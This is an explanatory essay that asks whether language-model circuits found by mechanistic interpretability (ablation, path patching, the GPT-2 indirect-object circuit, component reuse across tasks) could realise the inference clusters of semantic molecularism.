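# Component reuse, self-repair and redundancy in language model circuits, and what they mean for semantic molecularism

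## Inference clusters and circuits: the two ideas being compared

Semantic molecularism is the view in the philosophy of language that an expression's meaning depends on a small, privileged subset of the inferences speakers make with it. The meaning of "bachelor", for example, might depend on the inference from "he is a bachelor" to "he is unmarried", and on very little else. In mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, a circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that researchers credit with producing one behaviour. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers have described circuits for comparing numbers, for continuing a repeated sequence and for choosing the right name in a sentence about two people.

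Molecularists hold that a few of the many connections between words settle what a word means. Interpretability researchers similarly hold that a few parts of a large network produce its behavior. A circuit might therefore be the physical form of the connections molecularists have argued about for decades. Whether it can be depends partly on philosophy and partly on how circuits behave in experiments, and some experimental results pose problems for the idea.

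### How many inferences belong to a meaning

Someone who learns that there is a squirrel in the garden can infer that it is an animal, that it is not a building, and perhaps that the bird feeder will soon be empty. Which of these inferences belong to the meaning of "squirrel"?

Atomists answer that none of them do. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Holism* (1998), defines atomism as the view that a sentence or belief has its content independently of its relations to any other. Atomists usually explain meaning by a causal link between word and thing instead of by inference, so "cat" means what it does because of the way cats prompt people to use it. Jerry Fodor, the best-known atomist, accepts the consequence that a mind could have exactly one belief. The causal approach works best for words like "cat" and "red", and much less well for "unless" or "of", which nobody applies to an object by pointing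 at it.

Molecularists answer that a few of a word's inferences determine its meaning. Block's examples are "bachelor", whose meaning a molecularist might give as "man who has never married", and "and". Very few inferences are relevant to "and". One may infer p from "p and q", and "p and q" from p together with q. A molecularist can say that these inferences have a special status and that the meaning of "and" consists in their having that status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014, substantially revised October 2026) gives the example of "kill", whose meaning depends on those of "cause" and "die" but not on those of most other words.

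For holists the answer is all of them, and the dependence spreads along chains of connected words. "Squirrel" connects to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", and such chains eventually reach the whole vocabulary. The encyclopedia defines meaning holism as the view that the things that determine the meanings of our terms are so interconnected that a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the rest.

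(Some writers use "molecularism" for a different claim, which Michael Dummett defended, that sentences are the basic units of meaning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) considers that claim in connection with language models and settles on a larger unit, a connected body of text, because the same sentence can mean different things in different contexts. The molecularism at issue here is the one about inferences.)

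Most arguments for holism that start from inference rest on a short piece of reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in three lines. In paraphrase:

1. At least some of the inferences an expression takes part in belong to its meaning.
2. If some of them belong to its meaning, all of them do.
3. Therefore all of them belong to its meaning.

Atomists usually deny the first line, while molecularists accept it and deny the second. But W. V. Quine's attack on the notion of truth in virtue of meaning left molecularists with no agreed way to separate the inferences that make up a meaning from those that merely happen to be good. Fodor and Ernest Lepore therefore regard molecularism as an unstable position that leads to holism. Circuits are interesting here because molecularists still need an account of how to separate the two kinds of inference.

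### What a cluster has to be

Here, an *inference cluster* is the set of inferences that, for a molecularist, determines the meaning of one expression. Such a set must meet three conditions, which come from the definitions and the standard objections to holism.

A cluster has to be **bounded**. Block describes it as a relatively small part of the web of sentences, and the size matters because molecularism denies that a word's meaning depends on the whole web. If the cluster for "kill" included half the language, the view would in effect be holism.

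The cluster also has to be **privileged**. Speakers infer "unmarried" from "bachelor", and Block notes that some also infer "dislikes commitment", but only the first inference is a candidate for being part of the meaning. Frequency alone can't explain the difference, because people constantly infer "expensive" from "gold", and that inference would stop being a good one if the price fell far enough, with no change in what "gold" means. Christopher Peacocke calls the privileged inferences "primitively compelling". Other molecularists give different accounts, but all of them need something that distinguishes the inferences inside the cluster from those outside it.

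An inference cluster also has to be **stable**, over time and from speaker to speaker. This condition is a response to a problem for holism. If every belief I hold about elephants helps to make up what I mean by "elephant", then learning that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo changes what I mean by the word. Two people who differ over whether dogs make good pets would not really disagree, because each would mean something different by "dog". *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen 2024) applies the problem to communication. Plausibly, a speaker and hearer understand each other only if they arrive at the same meaning for a word, and on a fully holistic view they would need identical linguistic systems to do so. Holists mostly reply that similar meanings are good enough. A molecularist wants more than similarity, which requires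 clusters to stay the same while the beliefs around them change.

Molecularism allows clusters to overlap. "Die" belongs in the clusters for "kill", "murder", "drown" and "starve", and "cause" will appear in hundreds. But a molecularist has to reject the inference from "these clusters share a member" to "each of these meanings depends on everything the others depend on". People easily confuse the two claims, particularly when they are looking at a diagram of overlapping parts.

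### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every candidate for the next token a score called a *logit*. A final step converts the scores into probabilities.

At each token's position the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which begins as an encoding of the token itself. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, write it as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

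$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial encoding, $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the contributions of the two halves of layer $k$. Every part of the model takes its input from the same stream and adds its output back to it, so a part can cancel earlier contributions only by adding their opposite. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can ask how much each term contributed to the score of a particular word.

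The attention half of a layer consists of several *attention heads* running in parallel, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. For each position, a head computes three smaller vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions and gives more weight to the positions that match better. It then adds a weighted mixture of the values to the stream at the current position. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, illustrate this with the induction head, which continues patterns. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head puts its weight on the token that followed the first "cat", which raises the score of "sat".

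The other half is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and compresses the result back to the original size. The entries of the longer vector are the *neurons*. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which the heads route and combine information across positions while the MLPs transform it and often supply stored facts. A *component* is any part that adds its own output to the stream, whether a head, a whole layer or a single neuron.

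Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, so researchers also look for *features*, which are directions in the space of activations that respond to one identifiable property of the text. An activation is the value some part of the model takes while it processes a given text, and a direction is a particular pattern across many such values. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a feature that had a value of about 1.35 on the word "himself" in the prompt "He said that himself was hungry". When the researchers replaced "himself" with "him" or "he", the value dropped to zero. A reasonable guess is that the feature tracks the "-self" ending, or something close to it.

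*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses of the word "feature": neurons, directions, the units of a separate network that researchers train to break activations down into simpler pieces, and the nodes of a circuit. Two papers that appear to disagree about how many features a model has may therefore be using the word differently.

### Circuits, and how ablation tests them

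Researchers can represent a model as a graph, with components or features as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. A circuit is a part of that graph, and a researcher who proposes one is suggesting that it produces the behaviour in question.

Barez and colleagues distinguish two ways of looking for circuits. In one, the researcher writes prompts that exercise some ability, then searches for the smallest set of heads and MLP layers that can reproduce the model's performance on them. In the other, the researcher takes a single prompt and traces which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod 2026) gives an example of the second. Given a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates features for capitals and for states, then a feature for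 Texas, and these raise the score of "Austin".

Tracing alone doesn't show whether the parts matter, so researchers interfere with them. *Ablation* means replacing a component's output with something uninformative or out of place and seeing what changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other text. Millière and Buckner compare the method to how neuroscientists learn what a brain region does from patients with damage to it. If a model can't continue a repeated sequence after a head is ablated, that head was presumably involved in continuing such sequences.

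The same kind of swap also works in reverse. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but replace one component's activation with the stored one from the France prompt. If the answer moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which country the prompt names, and the rest of the model uses it.

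Millière and Buckner also explain why ablation results are hard to interpret. When a network spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts, removing a few neurons disturbs everything that relied on them, so a change in the behaviour being studied may be a side effect. Brain lesions pose the same problem, although researchers can undo an ablation in a neural network and try again.

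### The cluster reading

The *cluster reading* is the claim that a circuit found in a language model is, or marks out, an inference cluster. No one appears to have defended this full claim in print, but some people have defended parts of it.

One assumption behind the comparison is that language models make inferences in a sense that matters for meaning. Arai and Tsugawa (2024) defend this assumption in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that a sentence's meaning is its role in inference, and that everyday inferences such as "it is an apple, so it is a fruit" are more basic than formal logic. Arai and Tsugawa argue that models learn this kind of inference from patterns of use in their training text. If so, something inside the model carries out the inferences, and one can reasonably ask which parts do.

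Grindrod comes closest to the question. He had already argued, with Porter and Hansen, that language models embody a form of holism because they represent a word by its position relative to other words. In the 2026 paper he asks whether interpretable features undermine this, since they suggest that the meaning of "king" might be a combination of ingredients like *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. He concludes that the holistic picture can survive, provided the features are countable. His paper is mostly about features, but a circuit is a more promising candidate for the molecularist because it has steps. The route from Dallas to Texas to Austin at least looks like a chain of inferences.

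The cluster reading is attractive because it turns a stalled philosophical question into an empirical one. Philosophers have tried to define which inferences are part of a word's meaning, and have not agreed. Researchers, by contrast, measure a circuit's boundary by removing parts of the model until the behaviour suffers, and what is left is the circuit. The hope that science might draw such a line is older than language models. Block reports that William Lycan and Georges Rey expected empirical psychology to settle a similar puzzle about which causes and effects of pain are part of what pain *is*. Block doubted that success there would carry over to meaning, because a theory of meaning would seem to need the distinction Quine had attacked. Anyone who adopts the cluster reading is in effect hoping that Block was too pessimistic.

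One reason to think he wasn't is that researchers can find circuits both for inferences a molecularist would count as part of a word's meaning and for inferences they would not. The circuit for Dallas and Austin is small, but hardly anyone would count the geographical fact that Dallas is in Texas as part of what "Dallas" means. Arai and Tsugawa's argument leads us to expect this. "All bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" appear in a model's training text with no label to show which is true by meaning and which is a claim about cows, and the model learns both in the same way. Their argument is about training, however, and does not draw on a model's internals. A model could still use different mechanisms for two things it learned the same way, and inferences that hold in every context may leave a different trace from those that hold only in some. So the argument does not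 refute the cluster reading, but a defender of that reading has to find something in the circuit besides its small size that marks the inference as part of the meaning.

Grindrod describes his subject as the picture of meaning that seems built into language models, which might or might not be the correct picture for human speakers. Likewise, evidence about circuits is primarily evidence about how a model handles words, and drawing a conclusion about English from it requires a further argument.

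### Tasks and parts, expressions and inferences

Even before we consider any experiments, the two ideas differ in two respects. Researchers identify a circuit by a task whereas philosophers identify a cluster by an expression, and a circuit consists of parts rather than inferences, which are what make up a cluster.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend a standard distinction between the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal signal, and its *content*, what the signal represents. Heads and neurons are at best vehicles, while inferences hold between contents, so a list of twenty attention heads is not yet a list of inferences. To turn it into one, a defender of the cluster reading needs to say which inference each part or connection carries out. Researchers can sometimes do something like this, as with the Texas feature.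 The weaker form of the cluster reading, on which a circuit merely marks out a cluster, requires only that the boundary around the parts correspond to a boundary around some inferences.

Tasks also differ from expressions in that they depend on what an investigator wants to explain. Williams and colleagues stress that the search for a mechanism typically begins with a phenomenon somebody wants explained, and that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, only divisions that serve different purposes. An engineer can accept this, but it is a problem for a molecularist, because the meaning of "kill" is not supposed to vary with an investigator's interests.

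Finding a circuit for a task about one expression does not show that the inference tested is privileged, because the researcher chose that inference when she wrote the prompts. Suppose she wants the cluster for "kill" and writes a thousand prompts of the form "The frost killed the plant, so the plant is", expecting "dead". She will very likely find a set of components that produces the answer, but she would also have found one if she had written prompts about killing and prison sentences. A fairer design would sample uses of "kill" of every sort and check whether a small group of components serves all of them while the others vary with the subject matter. Such a result would be evidence for the cluster reading, and it would bear on stability as well as privilege.

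If no such group stood out, the result would better fit the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's theory that only some of the beliefs a person associates with a word matter in a given conversation. When someone offers sugar for the coffee, the relevant belief is that sugar is sweet, not anything about the history of the sugar trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this looks like molecularism within each context, except that the relevant subset changes between contexts, whereas an ordinary molecularist keeps it fixed. A circuit that a researcher traces on one prompt resembles Bilgrami's shifting subset more than it resembles a cluster.

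None of this rules out the cluster reading, but it does make it a hypothesis that needs evidence. Even if someone can pair circuits with expressions and parts with inferences, the boundary of the circuit has to be a good guide to the boundary of the cluster, and three experimental findings put that in doubt. The first is *reuse*. One component often contributes to several different tasks, so circuits for different behaviours overlap. The second is *self-repair*, in which later parts of a model offset the ablation of an earlier part, so removing an important part can appear to do little harm. The third is *incomplete explanation*. As Barez and colleagues acknowledge, an analysis can identify a genuine causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

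## A circuit worked through: choosing the right name in GPT-2 small

All three difficulties turned up in one early circuit, which researchers still use as a test case. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which is tiny by current standards. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, call the task the canonical interpretability benchmark for this model. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, used this circuit, among others, to test whether an AI agent could work out what each part of a circuit does.

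### The task

The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave"; "John" is the subject. Wang and colleagues built sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random, and subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. This *logit difference* averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences, although its probability averaged only 49%, because many other words can follow "to".

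### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a simple procedure that finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name.

*Duplicate token heads* detect the repetition. At the second "John" they attend to the first "John" and add information about its position to the residual stream. Induction heads, which normally continue repeated patterns, provide the same information in two steps. First, a *previous token head* in an earlier layer marks "went" as the word that follows "John". Then, at the second "John", the induction heads use that mark to attend to "went". In an ordinary repeated sequence this would raise the score of "went", but here later heads use the result to locate the first "John".

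Four *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for subject, work at the last word of the sentence, "to". On average they put about half their attention on the second "John", where they collect the information about the repetition. Their output feeds into the queries of the heads that choose the name, turning those heads' attention away from both occurrences of "John".

The three *name mover heads* therefore attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it, which raises its logit. They copy almost any name. When Wang and colleagues passed names through these heads' weights, the same name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

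Two *negative name mover heads* instead lower the score of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would help because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The circuit contains 26 heads, including eight backup heads that take over the copying only when someone ablates the name movers. Haklay and colleagues give the circuit's size as 18 heads, so they seem to have left out the backups. A head can matter to the task at one word but not at another, so Wang and colleagues count pairs of a head and a position. The circuit contains 1.1% of the model's pairs, which looks small enough for a molecularist.

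### What to put in a head's place

The result of ablating a head depends on what replaces its output. Wang and colleagues first tried zeros (*zero ablation*) and found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's average output as a constant. They used *mean ablation* instead, replacing the output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". No name repeats in these sentences, so the average preserves the grammar but loses the information about which name occurred twice. A third option, *resample ablation*, uses the head's output on a single other text.

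Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these methods differ mostly in how much they remove. On their scale, a component at 1 has its normal output. At 0 it carries no information about which of two answers is right, and at −1 it favours the wrong answer as strongly as it normally favours the right one. Every zero, mean or resample ablation moves the component to a point on this scale that depends on the data, not on a choice by the researcher.

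The S-inhibition heads show how much this can matter. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. With random new names in the same places, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the original names but "Mary" and "John" swapped in the opening clause, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". When Mary became the giver, which reversed both the repeated name and its position, it fell to −3.16. A simple formula approximates the results, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

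$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the heads carry the correct position of the repeated name and −1 if they carry the reverse. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is defined the same way for the name's identity, except that it is 0 if the name is random. The heads mostly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, and which name it was matters less.

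### Tracing the circuit backwards

Ablating a head can show that it matters without showing which later parts use its output. For that, Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching*, which changes what one head contributes to one destination. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three random names, and store the outputs of all the heads.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the head under study its output from the random-name version and holding every other head at its original output. Record what reaches the destination, which might be the final vector or another head's query.
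3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only what reaches the destination, and let everything after that point recompute.

If the logit difference drops sharply, the path from the head to the destination matters. Wang and colleagues started from the logits and found that only a few late heads, the name movers and negative name movers, had a large effect on them. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. They traced the S-inhibition heads' values back to the duplicate token and induction heads, and the induction heads' keys back to the previous token heads.

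Path patching is useful because a component can influence the answer both directly and through later components. Its *direct effect* is what its output adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays fixed. Its *total effect* is how much that logit changes when a researcher ablates the component and later components recompute their outputs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Mary" has a logit of 15. This includes 2 that one head adds directly and 3 from a later head that depends on the first head's output. If a researcher ablates the first head and holds the later one at its usual output, the logit falls to 13, so the direct effect is 2. If she lets the later head's output change, its contribution disappears too and the logit falls to 10, so the total effect is 5. The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect. If the later head instead added an extra 1.5 after the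 ablation, the logit would fall only to 14.5, and the total effect would be 0.5.

The S-inhibition heads are a real case of a large total effect with little direct effect. They are not among the few heads that strongly affect the logits directly, yet changing their output can reverse the model's choice. (When the destination is the final vector, path patching measures something close to the direct effect. It blocks every route through another attention head but still lets the signal pass through MLP layers.)

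### Whether the circuit makes an inference

Someone who reads that John gave a drink to somebody can infer that the recipient was not John, and was therefore Mary, the only person with him. Part of this inference plausibly depends on the meaning of "give". But two of the 15 templates end with one person *saying* something to the other, and the proposed circuit is the same for all 15, so it doesn't seem specific to giving.

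In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. This doesn't change who gets the milk, but Mary's name now occurs twice, and the model preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they added a sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The model seems to rely heavily on which name is repeated, and in the original templates that is always the giver's.

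The circuit discards "John" because the name occurs twice, without any premise that rules him out. One could still call this inference by elimination, or disjunctive syllogism: it was Mary or John, it wasn't John, so it was Mary. A molecularist might well include that form in the inference cluster for "or", although the input sentence contains no "or".

The model's behaviour on the task also depends on details that should be irrelevant to any such inference. The original measure only compared the two names' scores. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead required GPT-2 small to produce the correct name, which it did on 79.7% of 300 prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255. They suspected interference from a feature that responds to cryptographic keys, but removing that feature did not restore the model's accuracy, so the cause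 remains unknown.

Researchers' labels for heads also call for some caution, because anyone who reads inferences off a circuit relies on them. Haklay and colleagues re-examined a supposed previous token head in another model's circuit for the same task. The head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time across 150 samples of ordinary text.

The name circuit selects a name and copies it, but does not determine any word's meaning. It can test the cluster reading only as a model case, by showing what happens to a well-studied circuit's boundary when researchers intervene on the circuit. If that boundary is unclear, defenders of the cluster reading need a reason to expect clearer boundaries in circuits that do bear on meaning.

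### Circuits closer to the meaning of a word

When a model recalls a fact in two steps, such as from Dallas to Texas to Austin, researchers can identify and change the intermediate step. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced this recall in a version of Llama 3.1 8B to 257 neurons and sorted 23 of them into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated such sorting on a different model and recovered the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 similar prompts. These circuits look much more like chains of inference than the name circuit does, but the inferences depend on geographical facts.

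Logical words are the easiest cases for the molecularist. *A Implies B* (2024) describes a circuit in Mistral 7B for reasoning from stated rules and facts. Some of its heads attend to the facts and others to the correct answer. For "true" and "false", *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) reports heads whose activations separate true statements from false ones, and Ahmad and colleagues study true/false verdicts in four models.

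The inference from "dog" to "animal" is closer to ordinary word meaning, but the evidence on it is less favourable to molecularism. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained simple classifiers to recognise relations between words from a model's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers identified opposites with up to 98% accuracy, but pairs like "dog" and "animal" with at most 75%. The information was spread across the middle layers, and ablating the features most associated with the dog-to-animal relation did little to suppress it. Diera and Scherp measured how these ablations changed the classifiers' predictions, and they make no claim about the model's own outputs.

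*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) concerns a related inference, from what is true of a category to what is true of its members. The models' judgments correlated strongly with how similar the category and member nouns were, and similarity explained many of their errors. Similarity should make no difference if the inference depended only on a special link between the member and its category.

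The best candidate so far is a circuit for finding opposites. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. To trace the computation, they trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers built from more interpretable features, then tested their conclusions on the original model. They found separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer.

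They could change each group independently. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the appropriate language, although they had to set the synonym features to about six times their natural strength. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

Having "large" as its opposite is plausibly part of what "small" means. But the account of the circuit is incomplete, because a crucial step, from the features for opposites to those for "large", seems to work by changing where attention heads attend, which the method cannot trace. Some attention heads turn words into their opposites, and *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports them in models of various sizes and designs, but we don't know whether such heads carry out this step. Lindsey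 and colleagues also say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Even if the gap were filled, a defender of the cluster reading would have to decide which word the circuit belongs to. The features for opposites play the same role for "hot" as for "small", and the prompt is a request for an opposite, so these features might belong to the cluster for "small", the cluster for "opposite", or both.

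## Heads and features that serve several tasks

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same features to find the opposites of "hot" and "small", and it does so in three languages. Models also reuse attention heads and neurons, sometimes for tasks that have much less in common. The amount of reuse depends on the tasks, the model and, to an uncomfortable degree, how researchers count it.

### From names to colours

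Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a model uses the same components for different tasks. If every task had its own separate components, a full collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. They compared the name task with one called Colored Objects, where a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table and end with a question about the pencil's colour. The two tasks share little grammar or vocabulary, but in both the model has to pick one word from a short list earlier in the text and copy it.

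GPT-2 small does badly on colours, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They repeated the path patching for the name task on this model and found the same kinds of head as in the smaller one. Then they traced the colour task backwards from the logits in the same way, and found three stages:

1. Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that "pencil", in the question, has occurred before.
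2. *Content gatherer heads*, working at the last token, collect information about which object the question concerns.
3. Mover heads use that information to decide which colour to attend to, and copy it.

Only the middle stage differs much from the name circuit. In the name circuit, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, whereas here content gatherers steer them towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers made no difference.

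To measure the overlap, they took the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads that qualified for at least one task, 25 (78%) qualified for both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and a negative mover head matter only for names, and three content gatherers matter only for colours.

### Switching on the missing heads

GPT-2 Medium answers only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its answer is always one of the three colours on the table, so it identifies the candidates but often selects the wrong one. The inhibition heads, which make the selection in the name task, are also active in the colour task. But they spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one, and replacing their output with output from another prompt slightly improved the logit difference. The negative mover head attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which researchers often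 take as a sign that a head is idle.

Merullo and colleagues therefore forced these four heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

The researchers had to know which colours were wrong to do this, so the accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong answers was bound to help. The effect of the inhibition heads on later parts of the model is better evidence. After the change, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, reacting to a signal against "yellow" as they do to a signal against "John". The connection between inhibition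 heads and mover heads therefore works for colours, even though the model does not use it well there by itself. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object to look for arrives too late, after the layers that contain the inhibition heads.

### How much overlap is a lot?

Researchers often measure overlap with the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of components two circuits share by the number that belong to at least one of them:

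$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For names and colours this is 25/32, or 0.78. One could equally report the share of heads in the colour circuit that also belong to the name circuit, which is 25 of 28, or 89%.

The choice matters more when the overlap is small. As a contrast, Merullo and colleagues cite a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2 small. It handles sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits have to be greater than 32, and it shares essentially no heads with the name circuit in the same model. But when Merullo and colleagues traced the year task in GPT-2 Medium, they found a circuit of 18 components, of which three also belong to the name circuit and four to the colour circuit.

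The overlap between the two circuits can be reported as 10%, 22% or 44%, depending on how it is calculated. Four of the 18 components overlap, which is 22%. The Jaccard index is lower, at about 0.10, because the colour circuit is larger. Nine of the 18 components are MLP layers, which the analysis of colours left out because it patched only paths between attention heads. If we count only heads, four out of nine overlap, or 44%.

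The cut-off also matters. Merullo and colleagues chose 2% because it was the lowest threshold that took in all the heads they had identified for both tasks. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) shows what happens when the threshold moves. The study ranks neurons by their importance for arithmetic in symbols, in computer code and in word problems, and then compares the top neurons on the three lists. As the lists get longer, the overlap rises to a peak and then falls, for all four arithmetical operations. The study's interpretation is that a compact core of neurons serves every format, while neurons further down the lists are more specialised. That seems reasonable, but it also means that a researcher could report a high or a low overlap by choosing the length of the list. (With a long enough list the overlap must rise again, since it reaches 100% once every neuron is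 included.)

Merullo and colleagues don't give a baseline for overlap by chance, but a rough one can be calculated. Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads, drawn from the 384 in GPT-2 Medium, would share about two on average, far fewer than the 25 shared here. Other pairs of tasks are a better comparison than random sets, because some heads, such as induction heads, are useful in many kinds of text. Besides the year task, Merullo and colleagues traced the circuit for sentences like "The capital of France is". Four of its 16 components, all mover heads, also serve the name and colour tasks.

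By that standard 78% is still high, but Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because its solution looked similar to the one already known for names. Their result therefore shows that two superficially different tasks can share most of a circuit, but not how often they do.

The overlap between tasks may also depend on the size of the model. Merullo and colleagues took the ten heads with the strongest effect on the logits for each task in two larger versions of GPT-2. Five heads appeared on both lists in GPT-2 Large, and none did in GPT-2 XL. Ten heads are a smaller fraction of a larger model, so the cut-off was also stricter in GPT-2 XL. Still, five of GPT-2 XL's top ten heads for the name task played the same role in the colour task, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover head, though they were not among the most important heads there. Merullo and colleagues suggest that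 a larger model has more ways to reach an answer, which makes it less likely that two tasks rely on exactly the same heads. If so, a model could use the same method for two tasks even when it uses different heads.

### The same task in other words

Components might be reused more when only the wording of a task changes. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with the original name circuit in GPT-2 small. Like Wang and colleagues, they repeated Mary's name by adding "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink. In a second version, they added another sentence about her. A procedure that discards repeated names should fail on both versions. The model still ranked "Mary" above "John", but the logit difference fell from 3.48 on the original task to 2.12 on the first version and 1.23 on the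 second.

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuits for the new prompts and found the same 26 heads as in the original circuit, but more connections. The original has 110 connections, and the two new circuits add 10 and 20, which carry information about Mary's repetitions to the heads that detect duplicates. The overlap with the original is therefore 100% in heads, but 92% and 85% in connections.

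They also ran the *original* circuit on the new prompts, with the rest of the model mean-ablated, and it did better than the full model. Its logit differences were 2.72 and 3.17. The ablation caused this improvement by removing every connection outside the circuit, including those through which the duplicate token heads could register that "Mary" was repeated. The heads could register only the repetition of "John", so the circuit was very unlikely to choose the wrong name. A circuit that gives the right answers on a new task may therefore work differently from the full model.

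Researchers can completely change the wording of an arithmetic problem without changing the problem itself. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues gave 13 models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in numerals ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers looked for the neurons responsible using *attribution patching*, a quick linear estimate of how the answer would change if a neuron's value were replaced with its value on another prompt, in this case the same problem with plus and minus swapped. They defined each circuit as the top 1% of neurons by this estimate.

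| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard overlap with the numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is more than ten times the chance level. But an overlap of 0.145 means that the English and numeral circuits share only about a quarter of their neurons, which is not much for what a molecularist would presumably regard as the same inference.

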